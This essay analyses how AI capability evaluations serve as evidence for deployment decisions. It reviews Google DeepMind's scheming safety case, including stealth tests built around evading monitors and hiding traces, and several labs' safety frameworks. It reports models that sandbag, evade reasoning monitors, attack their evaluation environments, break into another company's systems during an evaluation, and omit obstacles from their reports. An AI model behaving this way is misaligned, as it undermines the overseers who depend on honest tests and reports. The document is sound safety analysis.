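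Littlewood and Wright found such cases by searching for figures that would produce them, and they take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these. The mechanism is still relevant to AI. If the company's previous, weaker model solved six of the forty hacking exercises and the new one solves none, a broken grading program or sandbagging may be more likely than a loss of skill. The company should rule out both before it counts the score as evidence of safety.

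### What a developer must show

A developer that says several weak results add up should disclose every test it ran and show that the results all support the same claim. It also has to show how often a capable model would pass all the tests, since this can't be calculated from the separate miss rates.

The most direct way to check whether the tests are independent is to run all of them on positive controls, which are models known to have the capability. Suppose the company has five tests and 30 controls. About two controls should pass all five tests if the tests are independent, but about nine should if each control has a 30 per cent chance of hiding its ability. For five clean results to reach a ratio of 11.1, at most 7 per cent of capable models can pass all five tests. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 42 controls, none of which passes all five. Some of the controls also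 have to be models that hide their ability.

Few developers will have that many controls, but those without them should at least list what their tests have in common, such as the grading program, the prompts, the version of the model and any strategy the model might adopt. For each item, they should estimate the chance that it alone would let a capable model pass every test. Dividing 1 by that chance gives an upper limit on the combined ratio. If the limit is below what the decision requires, the developer needs a test that the item wouldn't affect. The next section examines this problem in a published safety case, where Google DeepMind's tests overlap.

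Checking a shared assumption can strengthen the evidence more than running another test. In an example with invented figures, Bloomfield and Rushby consider a correct system that passes its tests 98.5 per cent of the time and an incorrect one that passes 33.1 per cent of the time, a ratio of about 3. The ratio is low largely because the oracle, which judges whether each test passes, may be unsound. If engineers first confirm that the specification is easy to test, a sound oracle becomes more likely and the ratio rises to about 7.5, with no extra tests of the system.

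Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest trying different assumptions when the overlap between pieces of evidence is unknown. A harmless model passes all five of the company's tests at least 75 per cent of the time, because the chance of at least one false alarm is at most five times 5 per cent. A capable model passes all five at most 60 per cent of the time, because it can't pass all five more often than it passes any one of them. The combined ratio is therefore at least 1.25 however much the tests overlap, and it is 9.95 if they are independent.

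In the earlier examples, release to vetted customers required a ratio of 1.11, so the five results justify it however much the tests overlap. Going without the extra safeguard required a ratio of 5.6, so the company would have to show that its tests are close to independent to justify that decision.

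## How reviewers weighed Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model works against its developers, for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues). The case relies on sixteen tests, several of which overlap. Eleven months later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found reasonable support for some narrow claims about the tests, but only weak support for the conclusions that matter in deployment.

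### Two abilities a schemer would need

In the safety case, Phuong and colleagues claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it didn't share Google's aims. They don't try to show that it does share them. They considered three ways in which a model working inside the company might do such harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, or steering people towards bad decisions.

The first half of the argument is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to do any of these, situational awareness and stealth. It would need only basic situational awareness, which means working out and using relevant details of the setting it operates in. But its stealth, or ability to get around the people and programs that oversee it, would have to match that of the most skilled humans. Phuong and colleagues reason that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from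 sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

The second half uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two abilities. If a schemer needs both, a model that lacks either is safe.

The logic is sound, but it means that missing one ability is enough to clear a model that has both. Suppose that each set of tests misses its ability 20 per cent of the time in a model that has it, and that the misses are independent. A developer that clears any model failing either set would clear 36 per cent of the models that have both abilities. If it cleared only models that fail both sets, it would clear 4 per cent. The misses are also unlikely to be independent, because a model with both abilities is best able to recognise a test and hide what it can do.

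### Sixteen tests and their results

Each of the five stealth tests requires the model to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. In Cover Your Tracks, it must find an opportunity for subversion, alter or delete the traces and escape later detection. In Classifier Evasion, it must phrase prohibited content so that an active monitor doesn't flag it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a third test, Strategic Rule Breaking, in which the model works as a customer support agent. It can resolve tickets faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. Decision Sabotage tests whether the model can influence a person's decision unnoticed, and Oversight Pattern tests whether it can evade oversight.

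The eleven situational awareness tests mostly require the model to notice something about its own set-up. In Max Tokens, for example, the task requires a longer answer than a settings file allows the model to write at a time. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and editing the file.

Google reported the results of 50 trials in its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests and had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests. Google called the model's awareness poor and its stealth moderate, and concluded that neither was strong enough to reach the company's level of concern. The safety case therefore depended more on the model's poor awareness than on its limited stealth.

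No successes in 50 trials puts the upper bound on the success rate at 5.8 per cent. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would fail all 50 trials about 60 per cent of the time. Such a low rate is still reassuring for stealth, because a model that fails at stealth usually gets caught, and people can then stop it. Fifty failures are less reassuring for awareness, the ability on which the case most depends, because a model that fails to notice a useful fact about its situation alerts no one and can try again in its next session.

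Phuong and colleagues compared the model's stealth with that of human participants and set pass thresholds for the awareness tests. The reviewers quote them as saying that the human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and that the thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary".

Phuong and colleagues also listed many of the objections that an outsider might raise. Some concern the comparison with employees. A model may work faster than people, have more opportunities to do harm or write code too advanced for its reviewers to follow. A company might also oversee the model less closely than it oversees its staff, either to save money or because the model produces more code than anyone can check. Other objections concern the tests, which may be too hard or too specific. Better tools might raise the scores later, and the model might have recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose. The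 reviewers eventually listed twenty defeaters, ten of which Phuong and colleagues had already identified.

### How the reviewers graded the evidence

Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method the team used. Some of the others had not worked on safety cases before. Google DeepMind clarified the meaning of the main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

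For each claim, two members compared how likely the test results would be if the claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false. They expressed this likelihood ratio in words instead of numbers, grading the evidence as strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, or disconfirmation. These grades describe the strength of the evidence, not how probable the claim is.

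They graded each set of tests in three respects:

| Question | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity: do the tests capture the ability? | Moderate | Weak |
| Benchmark performance: did the model do poorly on them? | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transfer: does the model lack the ability that matters in deployment? | Weak | Weak |

The grades follow the same pattern as those for the company's hacking exercises, except that here even the narrow claim gets only a moderate grade. The grades are weakest for situational awareness, although the safety case seems most secure there at first sight because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored worst in that area.

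The reviewers gave low transfer grades partly because a deployed model may have memory, tools and instructions that supply some of the awareness it would otherwise have to gain by itself. It may also be able to combine innocent-looking steps, none of which requires much stealth. The team modeled the deployed system as eleven components, including the people who review its work, and argued that the tests covered only one, the language model.

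That last point is slightly overstated. The awareness tests have the model act as an agent on a Linux computer, where it can read and edit files. When Google later ran the tests on Gemini 3 Pro, it added software that prompted the model to reason and reflect between steps. But each test mostly takes place in a single session, so it could miss awareness that a model develops over weeks of work with persistent memory.

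### Why eleven awareness tests counted as about three

In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model can't complete its task until it realises that it has to change a settings file. Of the other two, one involves repairing a broken tool and the other finding information in logs. The reviewers concluded that there were only about three distinct tests.

If each test had a likelihood ratio of 1.58, like the poor test in the earlier examples, eleven independent tests would have a combined ratio of about 157, while three would have a combined ratio of about 4. A model that never generates the idea of changing its settings could fail all nine similar tests for that one reason, so the ninth failure adds little evidence to the first.

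Three is probably too low, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no successes on eight of the eleven tests, which implies some success on the other three. Only two tests don't involve a settings file, so the model must sometimes have solved at least one of the nine that do. Gemini 3 Pro later scored notably higher on one of those nine, Approved Directories, while its scores on most of the others stayed about the same. If all nine measured exactly the same thing, one score would not rise by itself. The tests overlap heavily, but the number of independent tests is probably between three and eleven.

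A more serious problem is that a model can fail these tests for reasons other than a lack of awareness. It may give up too early or be clumsy with files. It may also notice the solution and decide not to use it, in which case it fails the test even though it understood its situation.

Google later published an example that supports this objection. In the broken-tool test, the model is supposed to repair a calculator that gives wrong answers. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro considered doing this but then argued that in "these environments" one usually keeps to the tool provided, because a later check might depend on the strange answers. A model that follows this reasoning fails the test because it has thought about what the tester wants. In an easier version of Max Tokens, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the task was "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment/constraints". Knowing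 that one is being tested is surely a form of situational awareness, but it doesn't count toward the score in these tests.

Phuong and colleagues divide situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to reach a goal, and seeking new information. The tests mainly cover the second. This is a better reason for the weak proxy validity grade than the number of similar tests, because adding more settings-file tests would still leave the other two parts mostly untested.

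### The two stealth tests that mattered most

Cover Your Tracks and Classifier Evasion provided most of the useful evidence on stealth. A model with top human-level stealth should do well on both, so poor results are evidence that a model lacks it. Cover Your Tracks is especially informative because it requires a complete cover-up, from finding the opportunity to avoiding detection. Classifier Evasion tests the model against an active monitor, which is close to what a scheming model would face.

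Strategic Rule Breaking contributed less. It requires the model to plan over many steps, explore how the checks work and manage risk while doing its ordinary job. A model that plans poorly would fail even if it were very good at stealth, so failure is only slightly more likely in a model without stealth than in one with it.

The reviewers interpreted the remaining tests, Oversight Pattern and Decision Sabotage, in two different ways. In their main assessment, they treat both as weak evidence about stealth because persuasion, speed or a user under time pressure could explain the results. In a later argument against the safety case, they count both as weak evidence that the model has stealth, and note that models in Decision Sabotage swayed human decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.

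The first account seems more accurate for stealth, since a persuasive model may succeed without hiding anything. But Decision Sabotage still matters to the safety case, because steering people towards bad decisions is one of the three harms that Phuong and colleagues set out to rule out. If the test measures that harm directly, how well it measures stealth matters less. A success rate of a third or more gives little reason to think a model can't cause the harm.

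### Whether severe harm requires stealth

Even with better tests, the argument would fail if a model could do severe harm without the two abilities. The reviewers therefore looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without exceptional stealth.

Their best example is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when the security company's faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change got through the normal controls.

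Knight Capital is a poor example by the reviewers' own standard. Phuong and colleagues had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own thresholds, including a loss of more than $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. CrowdStrike meets the standard, but it was an accident, and the people responsible had nothing to hide. A schemer would need some stealth to make a harmful change look harmless. Still, CrowdStrike shows that one disguised change might be enough, and making one may require much less than top human-level skill.

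The published support for the high bar was also thin. The diagram of the safety case cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with the comparison to employees. Phuong and colleagues cite an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a paper by Ngo and colleagues to support the need for situational awareness. Cotra's essay supports the idea that a deliberate schemer needs some awareness, but she doesn't specify how much. Ngo and colleagues also describe ways in which a model can go wrong without situational awareness.

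The reviewers organised their objections into three countercases:

- The tests can't show that the two abilities are absent. The reviewers give six reasons, including possible sandbagging, narrow coverage and the general limits of testing a system from the outside.
- Human oversight may be weaker than the safety case assumes. Reviewers get tired, trust grows over time, and a model may help to write the programs that later monitor it or its successors.
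- Tests of the model aren't enough without evidence about the organisation. A company also has to control changes to the model, protect its test software and be able to resist commercial pressure.

These countercases are arguments that the safety case doesn't establish its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm. The second is the most convincing. If oversight is weak, the model needs less stealth, so its failure to match the best humans matters less. The broad wording of the main claim also depends on strong oversight. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had deliberately worded it broadly because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

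### Problems with the review

The reviewers gave no likelihood ratios in their main text, explaining that such figures would be highly subjective, that the tests overlap, and that the main disputes are about what the tests measure. These are good reasons not to give an exact figure such as 1.7, but the reviewers could still have given a range. Without one, readers can't tell whether "weak" means 1.2 or 3, or where "moderate" begins, so they can't tell from the grades alone whether the evidence was sufficient. With a 10 per cent prior chance of danger and a loss ratio of 10, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would be enough for a decision. With the same prior and a loss ratio of 100, even 3 would fall far short.

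The two people who weighed the evidence found the process valuable because it made them look at the tests from several angles. But the reviewers say the outputs "were not directly useful" and recommend the exercise only if time permits. Many of their concerns had emerged in the first week or so, when each member read the safety case and wrote down doubts. This suggests that the careful grading added less than the list of defeaters did. The grades could still be right, and the detailed work on each test, such as spotting the nine similar ones, was useful whatever grade it led to.

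The team also set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. This sensibly counters a developer's bias towards its own product, but it means the review is not a neutral estimate of the risk. Some of the team's demands are too strict. For example, the team criticises the safety case for not proving that the model wasn't sandbagging. No test could prove this, and a safety case needs only evidence that sandbagging is sufficiently unlikely.

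The reviewers also criticise the case for departing from the conventions of their own framework, which Phuong and colleagues had not set out to follow. Failing to draw the diagram in the approved way matters much less than missing links between evidence and claims, which are a fault under any method.

### A research exercise or a basis for decisions

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards they would apply to a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google had used it to make one. If it was only a research exercise, it is unfair to fault it for lacking a hazard log or a full description of the company's oversight.

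There is evidence for both views. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its misalignment levels as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and doesn't use them as criteria for accepting risk. But Google had cited the safety case in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the public summary that accompanied the model. Phuong and colleagues also expected their conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months.

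Google soon relied on the argument more directly. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, it repeated that the approach was exploratory. The same report says that outside testers had found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts judged that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. (The report mentions five stealth tests in one place and four in another.)

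So Google was using a result that the reviewers would probably have graded as weak to help explain away a worrying finding about a released model. That use requires much stronger evidence than research does. Google's judgement might still have been right, because it had other evidence. In separate outside tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, Gemini 3 Pro did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage.

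In April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, Google updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) so that one of its capability levels covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it has enough of both that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Under the new rules, a model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk. Deployment standards are therefore appropriate for any new version of this safety case, even if they were harsh on the original.

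The framework also sets a lower threshold for stealth, defining it as the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", whereas the 2025 safety case requires top human-level skill. A model could fall well short of the best humans and still get past basic oversight. Evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth would therefore do little to show that it was below the new level, and the argument would depend even more on the awareness tests.

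### Evidence that would have raised the grade

The reviewers don't say what would have raised a weak grade to a moderate one, but their objections suggest several improvements. The most useful would reduce the chance that a model with the dangerous abilities fails the tests for them.

In the awareness tests, Google could separate a failure to notice a solution from a failure to carry it out. It could do this with the easier version of Max Tokens, which tells the model that it must edit the settings file. If a model edits the file when told to but never does so unprompted, its failure on the harder version can't be due to trouble editing files. Google says it left the easier version out of its reported results. Publishing both scores for every test would take little work and remove one of the main rival explanations for a failure.

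It would not show whether the model had noticed the solution and chosen not to use it. To find out, testers could read the model's reasoning or reward it for success on similar tasks before testing it again. They also need to test other kinds of awareness, including what a model learns from its instructions and remembers between sessions. More trials of the same settings-file tests would barely change the transfer grade.

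For stealth, the best addition would be more tests like Cover Your Tracks and Classifier Evasion, set in Google's own working environment. Testers could ask a model to get a harmless but forbidden change past the actual code reviewers and monitors. If the model failed, that would be evidence about the oversight as well as the model, and Google would depend less on the comparison with employees. A larger group of skilled human participants would also make "top human-level" more precise.

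Google has started to check for sandbagging. For Gemini 3 Pro, it ran automated checks, and its staff also read transcripts from the misalignment tests. In several, the model showed awareness that it was in an artificial environment, but the staff found none in which it underperformed on purpose. In Classifier Evasion, the model considered whether to "sandbag" by dropping its secret goal, then decided to pursue it. These checks help, but they work best on a model that writes down its intentions. Given how poorly the experts did in the AI Security Institute's auditing game, finding no sandbagging in transcripts probably shouldn't raise the grade without training or positive controls.

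Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower than the Gemini 2.5 models on Oversight Pattern, although it did about as well on the other stealth tests. The drop could reflect a real loss of skill, a problem with the test, or a model that behaves differently when a task looks like a trap. Google sampled transcripts to look for faults in its test environments, but it doesn't explain this score.

Another approach is to add evidence about whether the model is inclined to scheme, which the 2025 safety case deliberately leaves aside. Such evidence could provide a second line of argument, but it is hard to interpret. In the discussion of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a reader asked why Gemini 3.1 showed more reasoning related to scheming than earlier versions. The reader suggested that the newer model might be more capable, more willing to play along with fictional scenarios, or less well aligned,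 and only the last of these would directly suggest that it had worse aims.

Outsiders can apply these improvements only if developers keep publishing detailed results. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reported gains in its tests of AI research and misalignment but gave no details, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Google judged the model too inconsistent to reach the relevant levels. Without scores for each test, a reviewer can't repeat the 2025 exercise that exposed the nine similar tests.

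If better evidence isn't available, a developer can narrow the claim. The reviewers recommend limiting Google DeepMind's claim to harm through scheming, in a specified deployment with specified oversight. Barrett and colleagues did something similar in their later study of a fictional robotics company, whose safety case included Google DeepMind's as one component. They dropped that component's assumption about oversight and developed a separate argument about how the company would oversee the code.

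## How developers decide when capability results are inconclusive

A company about to release a model often can't wait for better tests. If its results neither show nor rule out a dangerous capability, its decision depends on what its own rules require it to prove. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework, a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required for each.

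### What the frameworks require

A framework can require testers to rule a capability out, or it can require safeguards only once testers show that the capability is present. It can also set an alert at a score below the dangerous level, or require a full argument that the risk is acceptable.

The choice of framework matters most when results are inconclusive, as when a 6.6 per cent chance of danger remained after a clean result on the poor test. A framework that requires developers to rule out danger would call for safeguards in that case, while one that requires safeguards only after danger is proven would not.

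The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in early 2025 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could make a compelling case that the model was below it. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, also quotes the policy's requirement for an "affirmative case" about models that might pursue misaligned goals. The case had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels, which makes it similar to a safety case.

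OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, for example, if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws (called zero-days) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Read literally, this definition puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous, because a model that only might be able to do these things doesn't meet the definition. OpenAI has been more cautious in practice.

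Once a model reaches a threshold, the decision depends on its safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model at the Critical level needs such safeguards during development too. The company writes one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

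Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a response plan for its governance councils to review. In the hacking example, where apprentices solve fifteen of the forty exercises, the alert threshold might be seven. If better tools could at most double a model's score, a model that solves six would still fall short of fifteen. The alert therefore allows for imperfect elicitation, but only if the company has correctly estimated how much better tools could raise the score. It would not catch a model that deliberately solves fewer than seven.

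Each of these rules is incomplete without a figure for how much doubt the company will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every test result and on the wording of the rule but disagree about whether the company had met it.

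Neither EU nor California law sets a numerical threshold. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, as Stelling and colleagues note. The code requires each company to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, but doesn't fix a probability or a standard of proof. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. It is unclear what would count as a violation, and the fines may encourage companies to write vague commitments that are hard to break. OpenAI (2026) responded to both laws with a separate Frontier Governance Framework and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*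 states that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

### Precaution in biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections, called ASL-3, without deciding that the model needed them. In a trial where people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, those using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 1.7 times as high. Anthropic associated a fivefold increase with significant additional risk, so neither result showed that the model was dangerous. But Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger for Opus 4, which it had done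 for every earlier model. It called the ASL-3 protections precautionary and provisional, and released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections.

Anthropic had to show that each model was safe, and the evidence for Opus 4 didn't show this. The same kind of evidence was enough for Sonnet 4 because its result was further from the danger level. If the true danger level were a doubling, Anthropic would still have been right about Opus 4, but Sonnet 4 would have been uncomfortably close to it. The trial therefore couldn't justify the decision about Sonnet 4 without an argument for where the danger level lies.

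Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It applied the safeguards for that level even though it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High. OpenAI thus put the burden of proof on showing that the system fell below the threshold, although a literal reading of the threshold would require showing that the system met it.

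Both decisions fit the loss-ratio rule. In the earlier illustration, an extra safeguard was worth adding whenever the chance of danger was above 2 per cent, so a company doesn't need to believe that a model is probably dangerous before it acts. Once it adds safeguards, the company no longer has to prove that its model lacks the capability, but it does have to show that the safeguards work.

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. The CB-2 judgement needs much more evidence. If Anthropic is wrong about CB-1, it has imposed some unnecessary restrictions, but if it is wrong about CB-2, it may have released the model with protections designed for a smaller danger. Tests for novel weapons are also harder to validate, because no responsible tester can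 check whether a new design would work, and there are few positive controls. Anthropic's caution about CB-1 is therefore no reason to trust its decision about CB-2.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

A company's wording can change as evidence comes in, as it did with OpenAI's Astra model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. It had judged earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to be at the High level.

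Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI nonetheless paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all agentic use of the model. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, so OpenAI did more than the framework literally required.

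By 1 September, OpenAI no longer had to rely on "cannot rule out". *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that made the evidence progressively harder to dismiss. Astra first scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

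Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the computer itself when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an account with no special rights to full control. On this evidence, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

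These successes are much stronger evidence than a high score alone. A harmless model would almost never produce a working attack by accident, and contamination can't explain how a model found an unpublished flaw. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because its definition refers to "many" well-protected systems, while the examples it published involve one browser, one operating system and V8. It could have demanded more examples if it had wanted to avoid the designation.

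### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation, having concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient was weaker than the evidence for the capability, because it was largely that testers had not seen harmful behaviour.

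One safeguard was training Astra to refuse. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would have about a 36 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The refusal rate therefore can't show whether the whole system is safe enough, because other safeguards, including programs that check conversations for abuse, have to stop what the model doesn't refuse.

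The other danger was that Astra might misbehave without any malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to build a trap in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of working on its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

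GPT-5.6 Sol is a positive control here, since its result shows that the trap can catch a model inclined to cheat. If a misaligned Astra would also cheat 56 per cent of the time, one clean test would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3, and several independent clean tests would provide strong evidence. But Sol's result doesn't show whether the trap would catch a model that recognises it. If some misaligned models always recognised the trap, further clean tests would soon add very little, as with the models that hide their ability in the earlier example.

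OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives some reason for this worry. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, it could underperform on tests without being detected. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. The company noted that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra generally respected restrictions better than Sol did.

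The loss of visibility makes one of OpenAI's other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitors may have missed more of its misbehaviour because its reasoning revealed less. For example, if both models misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 per cent of Sol's incidents but only 40 per cent of Astra's, Sol would have 80 flags and Astra 40. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to plant known misbehaviour in both models' records and report how often the monitors caught it.

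Undetected sandbagging would not cast doubt on OpenAI's cyber designation for Astra, because a model can't fake a working attack. It would make any low score from Astra in another field weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since the model could be hiding it.

### Mixed results for GPT-6.2

That problem became more serious with the next version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two models, Astra and the lighter Sol. OpenAI classified both as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It also classified Astra, but not Sol, as High in AI self-improvement, making Astra its first publicly released model at that level.

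GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber results were mixed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model ran code of its choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts on recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, up from 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, one of which let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But no model succeeded against a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

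OpenAI kept the Critical classification and tightened its default restrictions, though a developer making an inability argument might have cited those 15 failures. OpenAI's decision seems right. The Critical definition requires only one of its two conditions, so a model that finds and exploits zero-days can meet it even if it fails at complete attacks. The failures are also weak evidence about what the model could do with better tools or more attempts.

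OpenAI acknowledged that the precautionary restrictions limit some legitimate research into software flaws and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work. If defenders find fewer flaws as a result, unnecessary restrictions can cause harm, which the company should count when it compares the two kinds of mistake.

OpenAI's own biology tests showed little sign of progress. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that scores fell slightly on the tests for the High level and rose slightly overall on those for Critical. Outside evaluators disagreed. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some improvements and some declines, and two leading experts thought Astra was weak at devising threats. The blogger's best explanation is that Astra detected that it was being evaluated and was in effect sandbagging.

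GPT-6.2 Astra may have sandbagged, but this is unproven. It showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when told to. But the evaluators may have measured different skills, or the new version may really be slightly worse at some of them. Training the model on correct answers and testing it again, as in the AI Security Institute's auditing game, would help distinguish these explanations.

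Here, inconclusive evidence left the model below a threshold, the opposite of what happened with Astra in August. The layout of the system card makes this easier to miss because it separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess each biological threshold from "additional informational assessments", which include the results from Sequitur and SecureBio. The most worrying result was in this second group. OpenAI should explain why that result did not change its conclusion, though it may have good reasons to rely on tests it has used before. The company has at least begun to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology, and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards.

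The self-improvement classification rested on five tests of tasks such as finding out why an experiment failed, writing faster code for OpenAI's chips and training a small language model in less time. thezvi doubts that the tests give a complete picture but thinks they are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. OpenAI has far more of that experience than any outsider, so this part of the evidence is difficult to check.

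OpenAI released the models despite some warning signs. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, and both were initially easier to jailbreak. The company adjusted the models' refusal behavior and is still investigating the omissions. An unexplained decline in honesty is especially concerning in a model that does AI research, because OpenAI's threat model includes misleading reports of experiments that later safety decisions depend on.

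### Gemini 4 Argon and the word "approaching"

In its autumn 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three capability levels (quoted by thezvi): significant help with high-impact cyberattacks, information that could contribute to severe biological harm, and stealth and situational awareness that might let a model evade human oversight. Google added safeguards, built a system for monitoring agents and responding to what they do, and released the model with restricted initial access.

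Google hedges twice here. It says only that it can't rule out that Argon is approaching the level, and a model approaching a level hasn't reached it. The statement would be true whether the chance that Argon had reached the level was 2 per cent or 40 per cent, and those figures could call for very different decisions. In the earlier illustration, a 2 per cent chance of danger was low enough for release to vetted customers but not to the public, and a 40 per cent chance was too high for either.

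Google was also describing the "unmitigated" model, meaning the model without its safeguards, so release depended on how well those safeguards worked. The company kept many details of the safeguards vague because they were trade secrets. That may be reasonable, since attackers could use the details, but readers must take the most important part of the argument largely on trust.

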